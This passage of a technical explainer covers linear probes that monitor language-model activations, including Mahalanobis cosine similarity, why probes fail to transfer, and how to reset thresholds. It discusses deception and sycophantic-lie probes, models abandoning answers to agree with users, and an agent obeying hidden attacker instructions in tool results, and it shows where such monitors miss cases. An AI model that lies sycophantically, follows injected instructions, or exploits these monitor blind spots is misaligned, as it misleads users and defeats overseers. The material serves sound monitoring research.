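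Steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, show a similar pattern. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared vectors found by optimisation with differences of class means in three models. The two kinds of vector had comparable effects on behaviour, although the cosines between them were at most 0.04 in absolute value.

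A low cosine can also accompany poor transfer, as Gilg and colleagues found between early and late layers. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found ordinary cosines near zero for most pairs of domains, but transfer varied widely. A probe trained on definitional truths had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones, while one trained on sycophantic lies had an AUROC of 0.60 on definitional truths. To predict these results, a measure has to take the target data into account.

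### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Mahalanobis cosine similarity does so by including the covariance of the target data:

cos_M(u, v) = uᵀΣ_tot v / (√(uᵀΣ_tot u) √(vᵀΣ_tot v)).

Σ_tot is the total covariance, computed over both classes together, so it includes the variation caused by the gap between them. If the variance is the same in all directions, the formula reduces to the ordinary cosine.

Mahalanobis cosine similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. The numerator of the formula is the covariance between the projections u·x and v·x, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. The probes (1, 0) and (1, 5) produce almost the same scores, so their Mahalanobis cosine similarity is above 0.999, while their ordinary cosine similarity is 0.20.

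To predict transfer, Ying and colleagues compare the transferred probe with a local one. They derive a closed form for the case in which the classes are equally common and the local probe has the best possible direction, Σ⁻¹δ. The total covariance is then Σ + δδᵀ/4. Let s be the transferred probe's d′ on the target data, and let D = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) be the d′ of the local probe. Multiplying the total covariance by the local direction gives

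Σ_tot Σ⁻¹δ = δ + δ(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)/4 = (1 + D²/4)δ.

If we scale the transferred probe so that its spread within each class is 1, its gap w·δ equals s. The numerator of the similarity is then (1 + D²/4)s. The two variances in the denominator are 1 + s²/4 for the transferred probe and D²(1 + D²/4) for the local one. Dividing gives

cos_M = (s/D) √((1 + D²/4)/(1 + s²/4)).

When D is large, this is approximately s/√(4 + s²).

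This formula gives different values for the two cases in the first table where the ordinary cosine was 0.2. The Mahalanobis cosine is 0.90 at D = 20, where the AUROC was 0.998, and 0.35 at D = 3, where the AUROC was 0.66.

The formula also explains why AUROC rises almost linearly with cosine similarity. Both increase with s and level off at high values, so their curvatures nearly cancel when one is plotted against the other. The next table uses the approximation for large D. The straight line in its last column starts at an AUROC of 0.5 and has a slope of 1/√π, or 0.564, the slope that Ying and colleagues derive for a similarity near zero.

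| Transferred probe's d′ | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.243 | 0.638 | 0.637 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.921 | 0.899 |
| 3 | 0.832 | 0.983 | 0.969 |

### Evidence from language models

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested the measure on pairs of truthfulness datasets, training a probe on one and applying it to the other. In Llama-3.3-70B, a linear fit to the Mahalanobis cosines explained 98% of the variance in target AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosines. The difference was smaller for ranking the pairs, where the squared rank correlation with AUROC was 0.95 for Mahalanobis cosines and 0.75 for ordinary ones. Ordinary cosines were therefore still considerably informative about which transfers would work best.

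The follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, added other layers, two smaller models, and datasets on gender classification and general language tasks. It measured AUROC on data not used to compute the similarities. The table shows R² for five of its eight conditions. The "variances only" column uses the variance of each coordinate but not the covariances between coordinates.

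| Model and data | Mahalanobis cosine | Variances only | Ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.438 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.675 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.936 | 0.002 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.438 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.717 | 0.656 |

The Mahalanobis cosine had an R² of at least 0.93 in all eight conditions. Using only the variances was no better than the ordinary cosine in most rows, so standardising each coordinate doesn't solve the problem. The directions along which activations barely vary are generally combinations of many coordinates, so finding them requires the covariances.

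The two papers report different R² values for the ordinary cosine on truthfulness data in Llama-3.3-70B, 0.56 in the first and 0.441 in the second. Both used layer 33, and the Mahalanobis figure was 0.98 in both. The difference may be because the first paper used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on 80% of the data, while the second trained on half. Training on fewer examples leaves more noise in the weights along low-variance directions, which changes the ordinary cosine but has little effect on the correlation between scores.

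### Limits of the measure

The high R² is less surprising given that the calculation needs a local probe, which has to be trained on labelled target data. If the local probe separates the classes almost perfectly, its scores are nearly constant within each class, so their correlation with the transferred probe's scores is close to the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the true labels. When the classes are equally common, the correlation with the true labels is exactly s/√(4 + s²). Computing the Mahalanobis cosine with such a local probe is therefore close to testing the transferred probe directly on labelled target data.

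Someone with labelled target data can compute the AUROC directly, so the measure is more useful for explaining which differences between probes matter. It can also compare two existing probes on unlabelled target data, since computing their scores requires no labels. A high value then means that the probes rank inputs similarly, but both rankings could be wrong.

The straight-line relationship weakens when the assumptions fail. Ying and colleagues obtained an R² of 0.79 when they used the difference of class means as the local direction, because it can be far from Σ⁻¹δ. Using within-class covariance instead of total covariance lowered R² from 0.98 to 0.83. In simulations where the share of positives varied from 50% down to 0.4%, R² was 0.84 because the line's slope changes with the class balance. When D varied between 0.1 and 2 across the simulated tasks, each task had its own line and the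 overall R² was 0.67.

Like ordinary cosine similarity, Mahalanobis cosine similarity isn't affected by mean offsets or misplaced thresholds. Suppose the probes (1, 0) and (1, 5) both have their thresholds at the midpoint in the source context, and the second coordinate then rises by 0.4 for every input. The first probe's scores don't change, so its accuracy stays at 0.93. The second probe's scores all rise by 5 × 0.4 = 2, or two spreads, and its accuracy falls to 0.65. The Mahalanobis cosine between the two is still above 0.999, and both still have an AUROC of 0.98.

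## Finding which part of a probe failed and repairing it

A transferred probe can fail because its threshold is in the wrong place, because its direction no longer separates the classes, or both. Five measurements, taken in order on labelled examples from the target context, show how much each fault contributes.

### Five measurements on labelled target data

The first measurement is the AUROC of the old direction, because it limits what a new threshold can achieve. The next three are the probe's accuracy with the old threshold, with only the threshold refitted, and with both the offset and scale of the scores refitted. The last is the accuracy of a local probe, which also has a new direction.

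In an invented example, the noise is equal in all directions, the source class means project to 4 and 7, and the spread is 1. d′ is therefore 3, and a threshold of 5.5 gives an accuracy of 0.93. In the target context, all activations are 1.5 times as large, which raises the spread to 1.5 and the gap between the class means to 4.5. The difference between the means has also turned by 48 degrees, so the gap along the old direction is only cos 48°, or about two thirds, of 4.5, which is about 3. An offset has put the midpoint along that direction at 7.5. The class means therefore project to 6 and 9, and d′ along the old direction is 2.

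| Measurement | What remains of the old probe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the old direction | direction | 0.92 |
| Accuracy at the old threshold of 5.5 | everything | 0.68 |
| Accuracy at a refitted threshold of 7.5 | direction and scale of the scores | 0.84 |
| Accuracy after refitting offset and scale | direction | 0.84 |
| Accuracy of a local probe | nothing | 0.93 |

The misplaced threshold accounts for the gap between 0.68 and 0.84, and the turned direction accounts for the gap between 0.84 and 0.93. A new threshold would therefore recover about 16 of the 25 lost percentage points, and only a new direction could recover the rest. If the local probe had also reached only 0.84, there would be no evidence of a problem with the old direction, because the classes would overlap more in the target context.

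Two directions with a low cosine may still rank the target data almost identically, so the cosine between the old and the local direction can't replace the last measurement. Mahalanobis cosine similarity detects such cases.

AUROC also distinguishes a useless ranking from a reversed one. Accuracy can't, because in both cases the best threshold on balanced data assigns the same label to everything and gets about 0.5. An AUROC of 0.5 means the old direction carries no usable ranking, while an AUROC near 0 means it separates the classes almost perfectly with the labels swapped.

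Refitting and measuring accuracy require separate examples. With 200 test examples, an accuracy of 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.026, so a difference of two percentage points may be due to chance. The local probe needs by far the most labels because it has thousands of weights to fit. If it is trained on only a few dozen examples, it may do worse than the transferred probe, and comparing the two then won't reveal a faulty direction.

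### Why one new threshold corrects both offset and scale

The third and fourth measurements give the same accuracy in the example, and this is generally true. Suppose each projection p becomes

p′ = k p + c,

where k is a positive scale factor and c an offset. If the new threshold is τ′ = kτ + c, then p′ exceeds τ′ exactly when p exceeded τ. One number restores every decision, even though two quantities have changed. An improvement in accuracy therefore can't show whether an offset or a scale change caused the failure.

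Comparing the spreads and midpoints can separate the change in scale from the change in offset. In the example, the ratio of the spreads gives a scale of k = 1.5, and the midpoints then give an offset of c = 7.5 − 1.5 × 5.5 = −0.75. This assumes that the noise along the probe direction changed only because the activations grew.

Refitting the scale matters for probabilities. In the source context, the log-odds of the positive class were 3(p − 5.5). Moving only the threshold changes them to 3(p − 7.5), which gives the average positive input, at 9, a probability of 0.99. The correct slope is the gap divided by the squared spread, 3/2.25 = 1.33, which gives a probability of 0.88. If a company sent every input with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 to a human reviewer, the wrong slope would send 24% of inputs instead of 52%, even though the yes-or-no labels would be the same.

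If accuracy rises sharply between the third and fourth measurements, the refitted scale is probably negative. Logistic regression on the old scores can learn a negative slope, which reverses their ranking, while a new threshold leaves the ranking unchanged.

A single threshold can't correct several contexts at once if each has its own offset. It also can't undo a change that scales each coordinate by a different factor, because this changes the direction the probe effectively uses.

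### Failures of direction

Truth probes applied to sycophantic lies are a clear case of a direction failure. Ying and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B science questions, then asked them again after adding a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. A reply counted as a sycophantic lie if the model gave up its original answer for the user's. They paired each lie with a control that had the same question and biography but in which the model kept its answer. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these lies, too low for any new threshold to help much. Local probes had an AUROC above 0.95, so the activations contained the information needed to detect the lies.

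Training the model further seems to have made this failure worse. Probes trained on four kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-3.3-70B's family, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. For the 8B models, the figures were 0.74 and 0.59.

The same probes scored about 0.55 on a dataset in which the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues labelled true statements in this dataset as lies because, in that context, the truth violates what the user expects. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary statements. The labels probably explain part of that reversal, since the probe had learned to treat true statements as lies. When a transferred probe ranks inputs backwards, it helps to check whether "positive" means the same thing in both datasets.

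More varied training data repaired the direction. One probe trained on all domains together did about as well in each domain as the best single-domain probe. But this required labelled examples of sycophantic lies, and Ying and colleagues warn that a broadly trained probe may still miss new kinds of deception.

Negation can almost completely reverse how a probe ranks true and false statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated versions. Probes from layer 4 onwards were almost perfect on affirmative statements, but those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones.

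Bürger and colleagues' model of truth directions explains how this happens. Along a probe direction w, the gap between true and false statements is

2(w·t_G + p w·t_P),

where p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. If w·t_G is 1 and w·t_P is 2, the gap is 6 for affirmative statements and −2 for negated ones. Poulis and colleagues found that t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and t_G only about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers t_G took over. Probes from those layers ranked negated statements correctly.

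Reversing the sign of an early-layer probe would fix it for negated statements but break it for affirmative ones. A monitor that is used on both needs a probe at a deeper layer, or training data that includes both.

Sometimes even a local probe can recover little. Poulis and colleagues also tested arithmetic statements with three operations. When the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, a probe trained and tested on such statements at layer 25 had an AUROC of only 0.59. The model may represent correctness at another position or in a form that a linear probe can't use, but a better direction at the same layer and position would hardly help.

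*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) separates three parts of a probe's failure on a new dataset. It first tests the old probe at the layer that was best for the source data, then applies the same weights at the layer that is best for the target data, which shows the effect of a layer mismatch. Retraining on the source data at that second layer shows how much new weights can gain there. Any remaining gap to a probe trained on the target data reflects a difference between the two datasets' directions. The first two repairs need target labels only to choose the layer, but closing this last gap requires labelled target examples for training.

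### Resetting the threshold with a few labels

If the ranking is sound, a handful of labels may be enough. The midpoint estimated from n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples has a standard error of

(σ/2) √(1/n₊ + 1/n₋).

With five examples of each class, the threshold error is 0.32σ, which lowers the accuracy of a probe with d′ = 3 only from 0.93 to 0.92. The number of coordinates in the activations doesn't matter, because the fit uses only the projections, whereas a local probe has to estimate every coordinate of its direction.

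*Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) reports a gain from a similarly small sample. Its detector, calibrated on ordinary dialogues, rescales activations to have equal variance in all directions before scoring them. On records of AI agents at work, about 14 labelled examples raised F1 from 0.67 to 0.86, and larger samples added little.

However, a small random sample may contain only one class. If 10% of inputs are positive, ten random examples include no positives about 35% of the time. Lavi and colleagues found threshold gains across datasets using 800 balanced examples, so their results are weak evidence for how well such small samples would work.

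In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a detector, Jev, on small samples from 31 benchmarks for sycophancy, jailbreaks, deception and other failures of language models. Jev is a commercial model rather than a probe, trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions about a text with calibrated probabilities. Turning these probabilities into decisions still requires a threshold. The median AUROC was 0.886, and the median F1 depended on the threshold.

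| Threshold | Median F1 |
|---|---|
| Default of 0.5 | 0.706 |
| Fitted on 10 labelled examples | 0.793 |
| Fitted on 20 labelled examples | 0.797 |
| Chosen on half the data and tested on the other half | 0.822 |
| Best possible on the test data | 0.849 |

Fitting the threshold on ten labeled examples closed three quarters of the performance gap between the default threshold and one chosen on half the data. That figure is a median, and results differed widely between benchmarks. Most of the improvement came from benchmarks whose labels had not been checked against people or known answers, especially four where Jev ranked examples well but rarely gave a probability above 0.5. On the eight benchmarks whose labels had been checked, fitting the threshold on ten examples lowered F1 by a median of 0.025.

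Even the threshold chosen on half the data failed on 10 of the 31 benchmarks. On four of them, it did no better than flagging everything. Those four benchmarks had only 7 to 27 negatives, so flagging everything gave an F1 of 0.82 to 0.97. On the other six, F1 was 0.013 to 0.156 lower than at the default threshold. Guo and colleagues note that a very small class doesn't explain these six losses. The default may already have been close to the best threshold there. If so, refitting could improve F1 only slightly and could still introduce errors.

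Their comparison with human raters shows why AUROC can't replace a test of the refitted threshold. On responses written by GPT-3.5, Jev and another automated scorer had AUROCs of 0.928 and 0.938. Chance-corrected agreement with the raters was 0.668 for Jev and 0.790 for the other scorer. The best possible threshold raised Jev's agreement only to 0.688. Two detectors with the same AUROC can have differently shaped score distributions, so one may allow better decisions than the other.

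### Correcting for class balance

If only the share of positives changes, the probe's scores within each class keep their old distribution. Bayes' rule then gives the correction to the log-odds:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(π_t/(1 − π_t)) − ln(π_s/(1 − π_s)),

where π_s and π_t are the shares of positives in the source and target contexts. If positives fall from 50% to 10%, the correction subtracts 2.2 from every log-odds value. This requires no labelled examples if the new share is known.

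When the share of positives is unknown, expectation–maximisation can estimate it from unlabelled data. It takes the average predicted probability as this share, corrects the probabilities for it, and repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing. When Guo and colleagues tried this on Jev, median F1 fell from 0.706 to 0.571 with an assumed original share of 50%, and to 0.690 with 34%, Jev's average probability over all benchmarks.

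Adjusting the threshold for a change in class balance fails when the scores within the classes have moved, because an offset can look like a change in class balance in unlabelled data. Suppose the class means are 0 and 3, each class has a standard deviation of 1, both classes are equally common and the threshold is 1.5. An offset then adds 1 to every score, which raises the average from 1.5 to 2.5. Someone who assumes the class means are still 0 and 3 would infer that 83% of the inputs are positive and lower the threshold to 0.96, when it should be raised to 2.5. With the offset, accuracy is 0.84 at the old threshold and 0.74 at the lowered one.

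### Centring and standardising each context

Centring makes the opposite assumption, namely that the class balance is known and any change in the average is an offset. It subtracts each context's mean activation from its own data and needs no labels. If positives make up a share π of the inputs, their overall mean projection is

π(m + g/2) + (1 − π)(m − g/2) = m + (π − ½)g,

where m is the midpoint and g the gap between the class means. Cutting at the overall mean therefore puts the threshold (π − ½)d′ spreads above the midpoint. With d′ = 3 and 90% positives, this is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 spreads. The probe labels Φ(0.3), or 62%, of the positives correctly and almost all the negatives, so accuracy is

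0.9 × 0.618 + 0.1 × 0.997 = 0.66.

At the midpoint, accuracy would be 0.93.

| Share of positives | Accuracy at the overall mean | Accuracy at the midpoint | Accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 75% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 99% | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

When 90% of the examples are positive, centring does much worse than labelling everything positive, which gives an accuracy of 0.90. Centring moves the threshold towards the more common class, but the best threshold is on the other side of the midpoint.

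Centring can work with unbalanced classes. If a probe with an intercept is trained on centred source data containing 10% positives, its threshold already allows for the distance between the mean and the midpoint. The same threshold works on centred target data if they also contain 10% positives and d′ has not changed. If the proportions differ, the threshold is off by (π_t − π_s)d′ spreads, where π_s and π_t are the fractions of positives in the source and target data. A probe without an intercept cuts at the mean, so it needs balanced target data.

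Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation in the target context. This removes a common scale factor. It can also undo factors that differ between coordinates and so improve the ranking, which changing the threshold cannot do. The standard deviations depend on class balance too, because the variance of a coordinate with gap g_j includes the term π(1 − π)g_j². This matters little when the gap is much smaller than the coordinate's spread.

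It is uncertain how much of the benefit comes from correcting the mean alone. Jain and colleagues changed the two corrections together in their persona experiment. Shire and Kim separated them for seven model updates, using balanced data. Pooled over the seven updates, recomputing only the means gave about 76% of the improvement in false-positive rate that full standardisation gave. For five of the seven updates, the individual improvement was too uncertain to calculate a meaningful percentage.

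### Dividing by the activation norm

Dividing each activation by its own length removes a common scale factor, since kx/‖kx‖ = x/‖x‖ for any positive k. This works on a single input, so it needs no other target data and doesn't depend on class balance. However, the probe must be trained on activations divided in the same way, and the division doesn't remove a mean offset.

Dividing by the norm can also create a scale error where there was none. The earlier probe had class means of 10 and 14, a spread of 1 and a threshold of 12. Suppose later layers double the length of every activation by adding content at right angles to the probe direction. The raw projections stay the same and the old threshold still works. After division by the norm, the projections are half as large as before, with a midpoint of 6 and a spread of 0.5, so the threshold is 12 spreads above the midpoint.

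A massive activation has the same effect. If one coordinate of an activation with length 50 jumps from 0 to 1,000, the length becomes about 1,001. For a probe with no weight on that coordinate, the normalised projection shrinks by a factor of about 20, while the unnormalised projection stays the same.

### Resetting the threshold without positive examples

Developers usually have plenty of harmless inputs and few harmful ones. They can score harmless inputs from the target context and set the threshold to give the desired false-positive rate. Shire and Kim used this method to restore false-positive rates after model updates. Freshly collected harmless prompts worked as well as stored ones, with false-positive rates between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target.

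Negative examples alone can't show how many positives a probe catches. If d′ falls from 3 to 2, the share of positives caught at a 1% false-positive rate falls from 75% to 37%, and the negatives' scores may not change at all. The negatives must also resemble those in deployment. *Beyond AUROC* warns that thresholds set on curated instructions may lack "calibration transfer", the ability to keep their false-positive rate on other harmless data. Mislabelled examples are especially harmful at strict thresholds. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold depends on about the ten highest scores, so a few harmful prompts mislabelled as negatives can raise it substantially.

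Unlabelled traffic can replace known negatives only if its composition stays the same. Shire and Kim tested a method that records the old threshold's rank among the scores of 1,000 traffic prompts and sets the new threshold at the same rank after an update. With 1% harmful prompts before and after, the false-positive rate was 0.98 to 1.09 times its target. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the false-positive rate fell to 0.12 to 0.31 times its target. On one of the two datasets, the probe then caught only 20.5% to 22.9% of harmful prompts.

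Setting the threshold by rank fixes the share of traffic that gets flagged, so the probe misses a larger share of attacks when attacks become more common. A probe with a d′ of 2 and a 1% false-positive rate catches 37% of harmful prompts, so it flags about 1.4% of traffic that is 1% harmful. If the harmful share rises to 5%, harmful prompts take up most of those flags, and the threshold has to rise to keep the total at 1.4%. The false-positive rate then falls to about 0.3% and the detection rate to about 22%, close to what Shire and Kim measured.

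### How many negatives a threshold needs

A threshold that gives 5% false alarms on a small sample may give many more on new data. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) asks how many negatives are needed to be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

The strictest threshold that a sample can justify is its highest negative score, with an alarm only for scores above it. Let t be the score that exactly 5% of all negatives exceed. The chosen threshold is too low only if the highest score in the sample is below t, which means that every sampled negative fell below t. Each does so with probability 0.95. For m independent negatives, the probability that all of them do is 0.95^m, and this must be at most 0.05:

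m ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) = 58.4.

The minimum is therefore 59. With 20 negatives, the chance that the true rate exceeds 5% would be 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

| Highest acceptable false-positive rate | Minimum number of independent negatives |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A sample of the minimum size gives a very strict threshold. On average, one new negative in 60, or 1.7%, scores above the highest of the 59 sampled. For a probe with d′ = 3, a threshold with a true false-positive rate of 5% catches 91% of positives, and one with a rate of 1.7% catches 81%. Larger samples allow lower thresholds. With 100 negatives, the second-highest score can serve as the threshold for a 5% limit, and the fifth-highest for a 10% limit.

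Gao applied this rule to probes on four tasks. One task was to recognise high-stakes requests, and 69 negatives were available for setting the threshold. To meet the 5% limit, Gao had to set it at the highest score among them. The probe's AUROC was 0.94, but at this threshold it caught only half of the positives in the test data, with false alarms on 1.0% of the negatives. Another task, which involved agents that operate a website, had 23 independent negatives. This is too few even for a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold, although the probe had an AUROC of 0.87.

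Several records may come from one task, so it is easy to overestimate how independent they are. If an agent makes ten harmless attempts at a task and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Gao therefore treated all the harmless attempts at a task as a single negative and used the highest score among them.

A threshold set on enough independent negatives can still fail when the data change. In AgentDojo, a test environment for agents that use tools, some tool results contain hidden instructions from an attacker. Gao's probe used the activations of a Qwen2.5-7B agent after such a result to predict whether the agent would carry out the instructions. Gao used 100 negative cases to set a threshold that would limit the false-positive rate to 10%, and the 95% upper bound on the true rate was 8.92%. On new user tasks,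 the false-positive rate was 18.67% (14 of 75 negative cases). If both sets of tasks had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate at least this high would have been about 0.2%.

The stricter threshold for a 5% limit raised no false alarms on the new tasks, but it caught only 2 of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's instructions. So neither threshold gave a usable alarm in that setting.
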